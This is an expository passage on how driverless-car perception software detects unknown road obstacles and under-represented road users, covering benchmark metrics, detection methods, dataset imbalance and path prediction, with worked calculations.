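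The other common score is the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall. Suppose a picture has 20 pixels of dog and 1,000 of road. The researcher lowers the threshold until the method flags 19 of the 20 dog pixels, and finds that it now flags 10 road pixels too. Then

false positive rate = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent

precision = 19 ÷ (19 + 10) ≈ 66 per cent

Real obstacles fill a much smaller part of the picture. The obstacle track's pictures measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). The proportions that Chan and colleagues give imply that an average picture has about 810,000 pixels of clear road and 2,500 of obstacle. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent therefore produces 8,100 false pixels against some 2,400 correct ones, and precision falls to 23 per cent. Software can filter out isolated false pixels, but 8,100 clustered together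 could form a patch 90 pixels square, which would look like an object.

Suppose the filtering works so well that only 1 per cent of pictures contain a phantom object. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the car would get 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Requiring the object to appear in three pictures in a row would help enormously if the errors were independent:

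36,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.04 false alarms an hour

That is about one every 28 hours of driving. But the errors are not independent, because a puddle that looks like an object in one picture will probably look like one a tenth of a second later.

Real hazards are rare, which makes this worse. If one scene in a thousand contains an unknown obstacle, as in the recordings Li and colleagues searched, then 100 of every 100,000 scenes contain one. A system that detects 95 per cent of these obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other scenes would give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Every picture in the SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks contains an odd object, so precision there is much higher than it would be in ordinary driving.

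Counting pixels also gives large objects more weight. A method that finds a cow of 19,000 pixels but misses a brick of 1,000 has still found 95 per cent of the unknown pixels. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted whole objects. On the obstacle track, their best method had a false positive rate of only 0.8 per cent, but at the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even by a lenient standard of overlap, and reported 151 that did not exist.

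The table shows how pixel scores on the two tracks have changed. The 2021 results come from Chan and colleagues, and the others from a comparison in *SAFe* by Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026). "AP" is average precision and "FPR" is the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall, both given as percentages.

| Method | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's uncertainty (2021) | 15.7 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 72.0 |
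| Training with odd objects (2021) | 85.1 | 0.8 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| Training with odd objects (UEM, 2025) | 94.4 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 4.7 |
| Comparison with text (VL4AD, 2024) | 78.7 | 0.6 | 92.9 | 3.3 |
| Unfamiliar appearance (SAFe, 2026) | 95.5 | 0.04 | 95.9 | 4.1 |

### Scoring uncertainty and unfamiliarity

A classifier ends by turning its raw scores into class probabilities that add up to one. The simplest anomaly score is whatever the most likely class leaves over:

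anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

A pixel's anomaly score can be calculated as one minus its highest class probability, which requires no extra training and almost no extra computing. A road pixel with a probability of 0.98 for "road" scores 0.02. A pixel showing a dog might get 0.5 for "person" and 0.3 for "vegetation", so it scores 0.5. The method fails when the network gives a high probability to the wrong class. If a pixel showing a tiger gets 0.97 for "person", it scores only 0.03, about the same as the road.

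On the anomaly track, this method flags 72 per cent of the ordinary pixels when set to find 95 per cent of the unknown ones. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still finds that simple confidence scores perform poorly on both tracks.

Another approach is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. This approach did even worse in the 2021 tests, with an average precision of 1.1 per cent on obstacles. One likely reason is that networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes.

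A more successful idea is to measure how unfamiliar something looks, whatever class the network would give it. SAFe starts with DINOv3, a large network trained on pictures without labels, which turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers, *z*, describing its appearance. A second model has learned from Cityscapes how common each such list is within each class. SAFe then combines the classes:

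p(*z*) = sum over all classes of p(*z* given the class) × p(class)

The value of p(*z*) is high for a patch of asphalt, which is common within "road", and low for a patch of a dog's fur, which is rare within every class. A low p(*z*) gives a high anomaly score. Finally, the program SAM3 outlines the objects in the picture, and SAFe averages the score within each outline so that the whole dog gets a similar score.

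These methods typically fail because ordinary things can also look unfamiliar. In 2021 Chan and colleagues tested an earlier method based on the same principle, and it reported 10,972 nonexistent obstacles in 327 pictures. They attribute such failures to differences between the test scenes and Cityscapes, particularly in the road surface. Detection has improved since then, partly through better descriptions of appearance. Delić and colleagues found that replacing a network trained on labelled pictures with a DINOv3 network raised average precision by up to 50 percentage points.

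However, SAFe is far too slow to use in a car. It takes 7.7 seconds to process a picture on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 25 mph travels 86 metres in that time. SAM3 accounts for three-quarters of the processing time.

### Training with borrowed objects

A network can also be trained on examples of objects that belong to none of its classes. The 2021 version in the table used pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, leaving out any that showed a Cityscapes class. Other developers cut out odd objects and paste them into street scenes. The network is trained to choose the right class for street pixels and to spread the probability evenly across all classes for pixels from the borrowed pictures. With 19 classes, that is about 5 per cent each.

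The anomaly score is then the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₉ ln p₁₉)

H is zero when one class has all the probability, and ln 19, or about 2.9, when all the classes are equally likely.

This worked much better than relying on the uncertainty of a network trained without odd objects. But the benefit may depend on what the borrowed pictures contain. Chan and colleagues report an average precision of 92 per cent on pictures with only animals, 79 per cent on unusual vehicles and 52 per cent on other things, such as tents and cones. COCO contains many animals, such as dogs, cats, horses and cows, which probably explains much of the difference. A method that compared each image with an artificial reconstruction of it, without using borrowed pictures, scored slightly lower on animals than on vehicles.

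Delić and colleagues argue that the quality and coverage of the borrowed objects limit what such methods can achieve. A developer who expects dogs and ladders can include them, which helps with known gaps in the class list but is weaker evidence that the method will detect an object nobody expected.

When objects are pasted into images, a network may learn to detect the pasted edges instead of the objects. Blum and colleagues included real photographs in their benchmark partly to expose networks that do this.

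The problem also affects lidar, for which there are few suitable datasets. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes test sets made by inserting computer models of objects into real scans. *DriveOSS* argues that inserted objects cannot fully reproduce how real materials reflect laser light or how objects hide one another. It uses real ladders, boxes, chairs and shopping carts, recorded with a lidar and six cameras, and reports that objects unseen in training remain a major challenge for current systems. None of its six groups of unknown objects includes animals.

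### Mapping occupied space

Software can also look for anything solid without classifying it. To make an occupancy map, it divides the space around the car into small cells. If a laser pulse returns from 30 metres away, the cells along its path must be empty and the cell at 30 metres is occupied. The cells behind that one stay unknown until the car scans them from another angle. Waabi's TriO uses a neural network to produce this kind of map.

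Pinggera and colleagues used a similar idea with two cameras mounted 21 centimetres apart. For each small patch of the picture, their program compares two explanations, a roughly level surface that the car can drive on and a roughly upright one that it cannot. It reports an obstacle when

ln p(images if upright) − ln p(images if level) > ln γ

where γ sets how much better the "upright" explanation must be. The program could detect objects only 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away with few false alarms, and it processed up to 20 pictures a second. Twenty metres is enough to stop from 25 mph, but not from 65. The program also reports nothing for patches without enough visible texture, because it cannot match them reliably between the two cameras.

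Li and colleagues tested a program that first searches lidar data for solid objects, which they had built to find candidates for the CODA dataset. It removes the points at ground level and groups the rest into objects by the angles between neighbouring points. A neural network then uses the camera images to discard buildings, vegetation and other background. In the part of CODA compiled without this program, it found 45 per cent of the large unusual objects, compared with 8 per cent for a standard detector. This is good evidence that searching for solid objects first reduces misses, but that part of CODA has only 399 objects, and the score does not count false alarms.

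Both programs are weak on low debris. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects under 5 centimetres high as harmless and left them out of their results, but a steel bar 4 centimetres thick could still burst a tyre. Li and colleagues removed the ground-level points partly to get rid of tin cans and small branches.

An occupancy map also leaves out most of the information the planner needs about an object. A dog lying down and a full rubbish bag can fill the same cells. By comparing successive maps, the software can detect that something has started to move, but not whether a deer standing at the roadside is about to run. A pile of leaves that the car could drive over may also look the same as a rock. The car will brake for leaves if the planner treats every occupied cell as a solid obstacle. Treating them all as stationary will repeat the Uber software's error.

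### Searching with words

Vision-language models can help tell a dog from a rubbish bag. CLIP, the model behind several of these methods, was trained on captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a matching phrase. The software compares each region of an image with the phrase "a dog" and with phrases for other things, then picks the closest match. A developer can add "mattress" by typing the word, without collecting or labelling pictures of mattresses.

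Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* that language-guided methods normally use a fixed vocabulary while running, although the range of unknown objects is unlimited. Their method uses CLIP to find unknown regions and suggest names for them. VL4AD relies on a handwritten dictionary of concepts, and the table shows that it does considerably better on the anomaly track than on the obstacle track. This may be because small debris is harder to describe in words or harder to see.

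*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding prompts for unusual objects raised its method's average precision to 75 per cent on the relabelled Lost and Found images, the highest of the methods it compared. This needed no extra training. But this kind of result depends on how well the prompts match the objects in the test.

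Listing what belongs on a street may be easier than listing what doesn't. SAFe prompts SAM3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives the lowest anomaly score to everything SAM3 finds that matches these prompts. Delić and colleagues added SAM3's outlines and these prompts to an older method, PixOOD, and its false positive rate on one dataset fell from 28 to 15 per cent.

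The same step can also erase a real hazard. A fallen branch is vegetation, and SAM3 might label a sheet of plywood as road. When Delić and colleagues added the prompts to SAFe on the relabelled Lost and Found pictures, average precision rose from 77 to 81 per cent, but the false positive rate also rose, from 6.7 to 11 per cent. They do not explain the rise in false positives. SAM3 may have labelled parts of some small objects as road, so the threshold had to fall further before the method found 95 per cent of the unknown pixels.

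Text labels and occupancy maps have different weaknesses, so there is a good case for using both. An occupancy map can include an object that no phrase fits. A label such as "dog" can then indicate that the object may move, which the map alone cannot do. The car must still respond to occupied cells that have no label, because otherwise it would again be limited to a fixed list of objects.

### How far the results apply to real cars

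The best methods now score close to perfectly on SegmentMeIfYouCan, but they do not always do as well on other streets. Delić and colleagues took methods trained on Cityscapes and also tested them on ISSU, a larger benchmark. UNO, which combines a classifier's uncertainty with a learned score for unfamiliar objects, has a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track but 90.5 per cent on one of ISSU's sets of road obstacles. At that rate, it would have to flag almost the whole road to find nearly all the unknown pixels. SAFe did much better on the same set, at 4.8 per cent. In the corresponding test of anomalies anywhere in the scene, its false positive rate was 20 per cent and its average precision only 29 per cent.

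Most of the pictures were also taken in good conditions. Night scenes make up 9 per cent of CODA and about 7 per cent of DriveOSS, but most of the reported collisions with debris already in the road happened at night. Chan and colleagues collected pictures of obstacles at night and in snowstorms but left them out of their main results. Their best method's average precision fell from 85 per cent on the main set to 41 per cent at night and 31 per cent in snowstorms. These results are from 2021 and from cameras alone, so they are weak evidence of how a car with lidar would perform. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a benchmark with more varied weather and scenes.

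Most of the tests score each image separately. These scores can understate how well a method would work on the road, because a car that misses an object in one image may detect it in the next, a tenth of a second later. They can also overstate it, because they do not measure whether the method detects the object early enough for the car to stop. Researchers placed many of the debris objects by hand, and the animals in SegmentMeIfYouCan come from photographs on the web, so these images do not test how well software would track a dog that runs out from behind a parked car.

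The odd objects are not always new to the software, because DINOv3 and SAM3 learned from very large collections of images that almost certainly included dogs and ladders. SAFe's results therefore show that software can find objects missing from its list of classes, but are less informative about objects that appear nowhere in its training data.

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, cannot certify a system as fit for the road. It is also a poor guide to how well driverless cars already on the road perform, because outsiders cannot run Waymo's or Aurora's software on its pictures. Those companies combine cameras with lidar and radar, track objects over time and train on far more driving, so their systems may do much better than the research models. A company could let outsiders check part of this without handing over its software, by running its camera network on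 the public pictures and submitting the predictions to be scored against the benchmark's secret answers.

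## Experiments on wheelchair users, children and others whose look or movement is rare in the data

Wheelchair users, children and people pushing bicycles are ordinary road users, but they are rare in the recordings used to train driving software. Benchmarks for unknown objects are a poor measure of how well software handles these people, so researchers usually train a detector on labelled street scenes and compare its scores for rare and common groups.

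### Counts in the public datasets

The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes, each about 20 seconds long, with boxes drawn around objects twice a second. A person or animal in view for a whole scene therefore gets about 40 boxes. The dataset's 503 boxes around wheelchairs could come from as few as 13 wheelchair users, and its 787 boxes around animals from as few as 20 animals.

In *nuScenes*, the most common of the 23 classes has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest. For the standard detection test, the designers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left 10. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) scored detectors on 18 classes instead. They counted a detection as correct if the centre of its box was within a set distance of the true centre, and averaged the precision over distances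 from 0.5 to 4 metres. The table shows the results of their best method, which combines a lidar detector with a camera detector.

| Group | Boxes in nuScenes | Standard test | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 208,240 | Merged into "pedestrian" | 89.2 |
| Construction workers | 9,161 | Merged into "pedestrian" | 63.9 |
| Children | 2,066 | Merged into "pedestrian" | 32.1 |
| Police officers | 727 | Merged into "pedestrian" | 16.1 |
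| Pushchairs | Under 5,000 | Left out | 45.4 |
| Debris | Under 5,000 | Left out | 11.4 |
| Scooters and similar devices | 395 | Left out | 42.3 |
| Animals | 787 | Left out | Not tested |
| Wheelchair users | 503 | Left out | Not tested |

A detector could miss every child and still do well in the standard test, because children account for less than 1 per cent of the boxes in the merged "pedestrian" class.

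The number of boxes does not fully explain the results. Scooters have about a fifth as many boxes as children but score higher, probably because they look less like anything else. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confuse a rare class with the dominant class in its group. For children and police officers, that class is adults. The score of 32 therefore does not mean the car would fail to see two children in three, and labelling a child as an adult is much less dangerous than missing the child.

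Another of their tests supports this interpretation. When they replaced the camera detector's output with the true boxes and labels, average precision on the six rarest classes rose from 29 to 74 per cent. The lidar had evidently detected most of these objects already, but the system had trouble recognising them.

Some studies exclude animals because they are so rare in the data. *SalienDet* (2023) does this when testing a method for detecting unknown objects on nuImages, a companion collection of camera pictures, as does *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023). A handful of animals is too few for a reliable score, but excluding them means a detector can fail on dogs without anyone noticing.

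*Argoverse 2* (2023) introduces a dataset from another group of developers and evaluates detectors on 26 classes, including wheelchairs, pushchairs, dogs and e-scooters. Its baseline detector did poorly on these four classes "despite significant amounts of training data". Waymo's public dataset does not allow these groups to be counted separately, because none of its four box classes is specific to any of them.

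People pushing bicycles are even harder to count. In nuImages, annotators mark whether a bicycle, motorcycle or similar vehicle has a rider. *CAR* (2021), a study of such attributes, lists 8,075 of these vehicles with a rider and 28,036 without. A pushed bicycle has no rider, so it gets the same label as a parked one. A network trained on these labels could easily learn to predict that a bicycle without a rider will stay where it is.

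The same study reports 16,378 pedestrians sitting or lying down, about a tenth of the total. One label covers both a person on a bench and a person lying in the road, so the count doesn't show how many there are of each.

For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), researchers annotated more than 90,000 people across several datasets. They too found that children, wheelchair users and people on small personal vehicles were extremely underrepresented.

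### Children and adults

Tests have found for years that camera-based detectors miss children more often than adults. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), 82 per cent of the methods had a higher miss rate for children, including the 24 best performers. The paper gives the average gap as 0.04 percentage points, but the figure is probably 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 percentage points.

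*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports a much larger difference. It tested eight detectors on four datasets, and in 30 of the 32 combinations the detector missed significantly more children than adults. The average difference in miss rate was about 20 percentage points. The two studies used different methods and pictures, so their results do not show that detectors got worse between them.

The 2019 study suggests two explanations. Children are scarcer in the training pictures, partly because many are at school during working hours. They are also smaller and move in more varied ways, such as running, playing or bending down to pick something up. Adding pictures of children would reduce the scarcity, but a distant child would still appear small in the image, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

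Size alone could matter a good deal. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 26 metres away appears as tall in the picture as an adult of 1.7 metres who is 40 metres away:

40 m × 1.1 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 26 m

Suppose a detector finds people only once they reach that height in the picture. With the same reaction time and braking as in the debris examples, a car needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph, so it could stop in time for either the adult or the child. From 45 mph it needs about 39 metres, so it could just stop in time for the adult but would need far more distance than it has for the child. Higher-resolution cameras and slower driving would both help.

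Ma and colleagues' best method also did much worse on distant children, with average precision falling from 37 per cent at close range to 1.5 per cent further away. For adults, it fell from 90 to 64 per cent. Some of the loss for children must come from labelling them as adults, which is an easy mistake in a camera picture because a small child nearby can look like a tall adult far away.

Posture and hidden body parts affect detection too. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on street pictures with detailed labels for each person's pose. They measured the equal opportunity difference, which compares how often a detector finds people in two groups:

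difference = P(detected, given group A) − P(detected, given group B)

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding joints in the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. This could make wheelchair users and people behind pushchairs harder to detect, because their legs are often partly covered, but the study did not test either group separately.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

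Few public datasets distinguish between people who use different mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with over 17,000 pictures, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals, and another with 5,819 pictures that includes mobility scooters.

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) recorded a larger dataset outdoors. Graduate students used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a car park in Montreal, and the researchers labelled more than 28,000 pictures. They then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people.

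Wheelchair users were among the easiest to detect. YOLOX, the detector with the best overall score, had an average precision of 72 per cent for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, compared with 44 per cent for pedestrians without an aid and 9 per cent for cane users. The detectors often confused the last two groups, probably because a cane is thin. YOLOX scored 27 per cent for people pushing an empty wheelchair.

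This is good evidence that wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect, but weaker evidence that a detector trained this way would work on the street. The researchers filmed everything on one day from cameras on 4-metre poles, and the same few wheelchairs appear in the training and test pictures. The students did not normally use mobility aids and may have moved differently from people who do.

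Mistaking a cane user for a pedestrian without a cane can be dangerous if the software then assumes an ordinary walking speed. At 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds. At half that speed, they would be only halfway across after the same time.

Tracking was less successful than detection. In one test video, annotators had marked 35 tracks, but the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451. In the other video, the best combination produced 34 tracks instead of 17. Some of the extra tracks probably came from false detections, but many must have come from the tracker giving the same person a new identity. Each new identity starts without a tracking history, as an object did in Uber's software when its classification changed.

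Wheelchairs also vary widely in shape and in how they move. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) used 467 newly collected pictures to test whether networks trained on other images could tell types of wheelchair apart. The networks did well on clear pictures but worse on strongly blurred ones. The study is mainly about making vehicles accessible to passengers, but a car on the road would also have to recognise wheelchairs in blurred pictures.

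None of these tests covers a wheelchair user who moves in an unexpected way. The best-known example is an anecdote in a policy brief by the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF, 2022). A researcher tested a model with pictures of a friend who uses her feet to push herself backwards in her wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her.

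This is a second-hand account, not a published experiment. DREDF does not identify the researcher or the model, or describe how the test worked, so outsiders cannot check whether the model misjudged her direction or only failed to detect her. Misjudging her direction would be an understandable error, because someone who moves backwards faces away from where they are going. Training on more wheelchair users who move forwards might make this error worse by strengthening the association between the way people face and the way they move.

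### Predicting the path of a person pushing a bicycle

The software uses an object's class to set an expected speed and direction before it has observed much of the object's movement. In the nuScenes dataset, for instance, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4.

A simple predictor can combine this expectation with what it observes:

predicted speed = *w* × observed speed + (1 − *w*) × expected speed

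The weight *w* depends on how much speeds vary within the class, *s*_class, and on the typical error in the observed speed, *s*_obs:

*w* = *s*_class² ÷ (*s*_class² + *s*_obs²)

Suppose a person is pushing a bicycle across the road at 1.4 metres per second, and the software has classified the pair as a bicycle. It expects a bicycle to travel along the lane, so the expected sideways speed is zero. Let sideways speeds within the class vary by about 0.4 metres per second. After a tenth of a second of tracking, the error in the observed speed might also be 0.4. The weight is then 0.5, and the predictor puts the sideways speed at 0.7 metres per second, half the true value. After a full second, the error might be down to 0.04, which gives

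*w* = 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.99

and a predicted speed of 1.39 metres per second. The wrong class therefore does almost no harm after a second, provided that the software has kept the tracking history.

If the training data contain hardly any bicycles that move sideways, the predictor might instead learn that sideways speeds vary by only 0.05 metres per second. After one second of tracking, the weight would be 0.61 and the predicted speed only 0.85 metres per second. More recordings of ordinary cyclists would not correct this, and could make the predictor assign a higher probability to the wrong path.

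A predictor that uses motion alone sets *w* to 1. It starts with no expectation that observations must correct, but its first estimates are unreliable because the observed speed is still imprecise.

Researchers usually measure such predictions by their average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and true positions:

error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) ÷ T

Here d₁ is the distance at the first moment checked and T is the number of moments. The table gives the error for the person with the bicycle, with positions checked after one, two and three seconds. The third predictor starts from a full second of observed movement.

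| Prediction | Person keeps crossing | Person stops after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Travels along the lane at 1.4 m/s | 4.0 m | 3.2 m |
| Stands still | 2.8 m | 1.4 m |
| Continues as observed | Under 0.1 m | 1.4 m |

Using motion alone is clearly best if the person keeps crossing. If the person stops, it does no better than predicting that they would never move. However, one of the two 1.4-metre errors might lead the car to hit the person, while the other might lead it to brake unnecessarily. Average displacement error treats them as equal, so a low score alone does not show that a predictor is safe.

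Many benchmarks also let a predictor submit several paths and score only the one closest to the path actually taken. A predictor can then do well by including the crossing among its paths, even with a probability so low that a car would ignore it.

Even ridden bicycles are difficult to predict. *Great GATsBi* (2025) notes that they combine the dynamics of a vehicle with the manoeuvrability of a pedestrian, and that earlier research mostly modelled them like pedestrians. Its method combines physical models of motion with a model of how road users affect each other, and the paper reports that it compares well with common methods for pedestrians and vehicles.

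Other methods, described in *Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction with Spatial and Temporal Consistency Regularizations* (2024), predict the motion of the whole scene without using object classes, so they can assign a speed to a rolling tyre or a running dog without first recognising either. But no published tests seem to score path prediction separately for animals, riderless objects or people pushing bicycles, so the case for class-free prediction in these situations depends mostly on reasoning like the calculation above.

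### More data, generated data or less reliance on classes

Researchers disagree about the best remedy, and the evidence for each comes from different tests, which makes them hard to compare.

Collecting more real examples is the most direct approach. Ma and colleagues found that the same lidar detector had an average precision of 30 per cent on the rarest classes in Argoverse 2 but 3.5 per cent in nuScenes, and they attribute the difference mainly to Argoverse 2 having more examples of each class. The comparison is rough because the two datasets group their classes differently. Even 30 per cent is far below the 77 per cent that the detector achieved on common classes, which is consistent with the poor results reported in *Argoverse 2*.

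For wheelchair users, a large company could probably collect enough examples. The nuScenes scenes add up to about 5.6 hours of driving and contain 414 times as many boxes around adults as around wheelchairs. Recording as many wheelchairs as there are adults would take roughly

5.6 hours × 414 ≈ 2,300 hours

at the same rate. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need less than three days. Finding and labelling the examples would take much longer than that, but it is feasible.

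The same approach works poorly for unusual behaviour. If one wheelchair user in a thousand moves backwards, the same fleet would need more than six years to record as many of them. Developers could collect examples far more quickly by asking wheelchair users to demonstrate how they move, but the demonstrations would cover only movements that somebody thought to include.

Repeating existing examples is less effective. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier method that trained the network more often on scenes with rare objects and pasted copies of those objects into other scenes. It improved detection of moderately rare classes, such as bicycles, but made little difference for pushchairs and debris. Pasting the same 13 wheelchair users into a thousand scenes would still give the network only 13 people to learn from.

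Simulation can provide more varied data. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90 per cent in tests at the university's track when simulation data made better use of near misses alongside outright failures. The result concerns near misses in general, not rare road users, so it is stronger evidence that simulated encounters can improve how a car reacts than that they can help it recognise people whose appearance is unusual.

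Liu and colleagues also mention a simulated dataset of 72,000 images of people with wheelchairs and canes, but caution that simulated data often lack the complexity and diversity of real scenes. Developers can simulate a person moving backwards in a wheelchair as easily as one moving forwards, so simulation is most useful for movements that are known but seldom recorded.

The third option is to make the car's response depend less on an object's class. This is attractive because sensors often detect objects that the software then mislabels. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the lidar detector had an average recall of 89 per cent when any class counted as a match. A car that yields to anything solid moving into its path would not need to distinguish between a child, a wheelchair user and a person pushing a bicycle.

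However, neither motion alone nor an occupancy map can distinguish a child waiting at the kerb from a post of the same height. Some researchers who predict motion without object classes have partly reintroduced them. The BE-STI method, for example, trains an additional network to recognise classes and uses its output to guide the predicted motion.

The software should probably use an object's predicted class mainly to add caution. It could slow the car for a probable child or dog that is standing still, but once an object is moving towards the car's lane, no label should override the observed movement.
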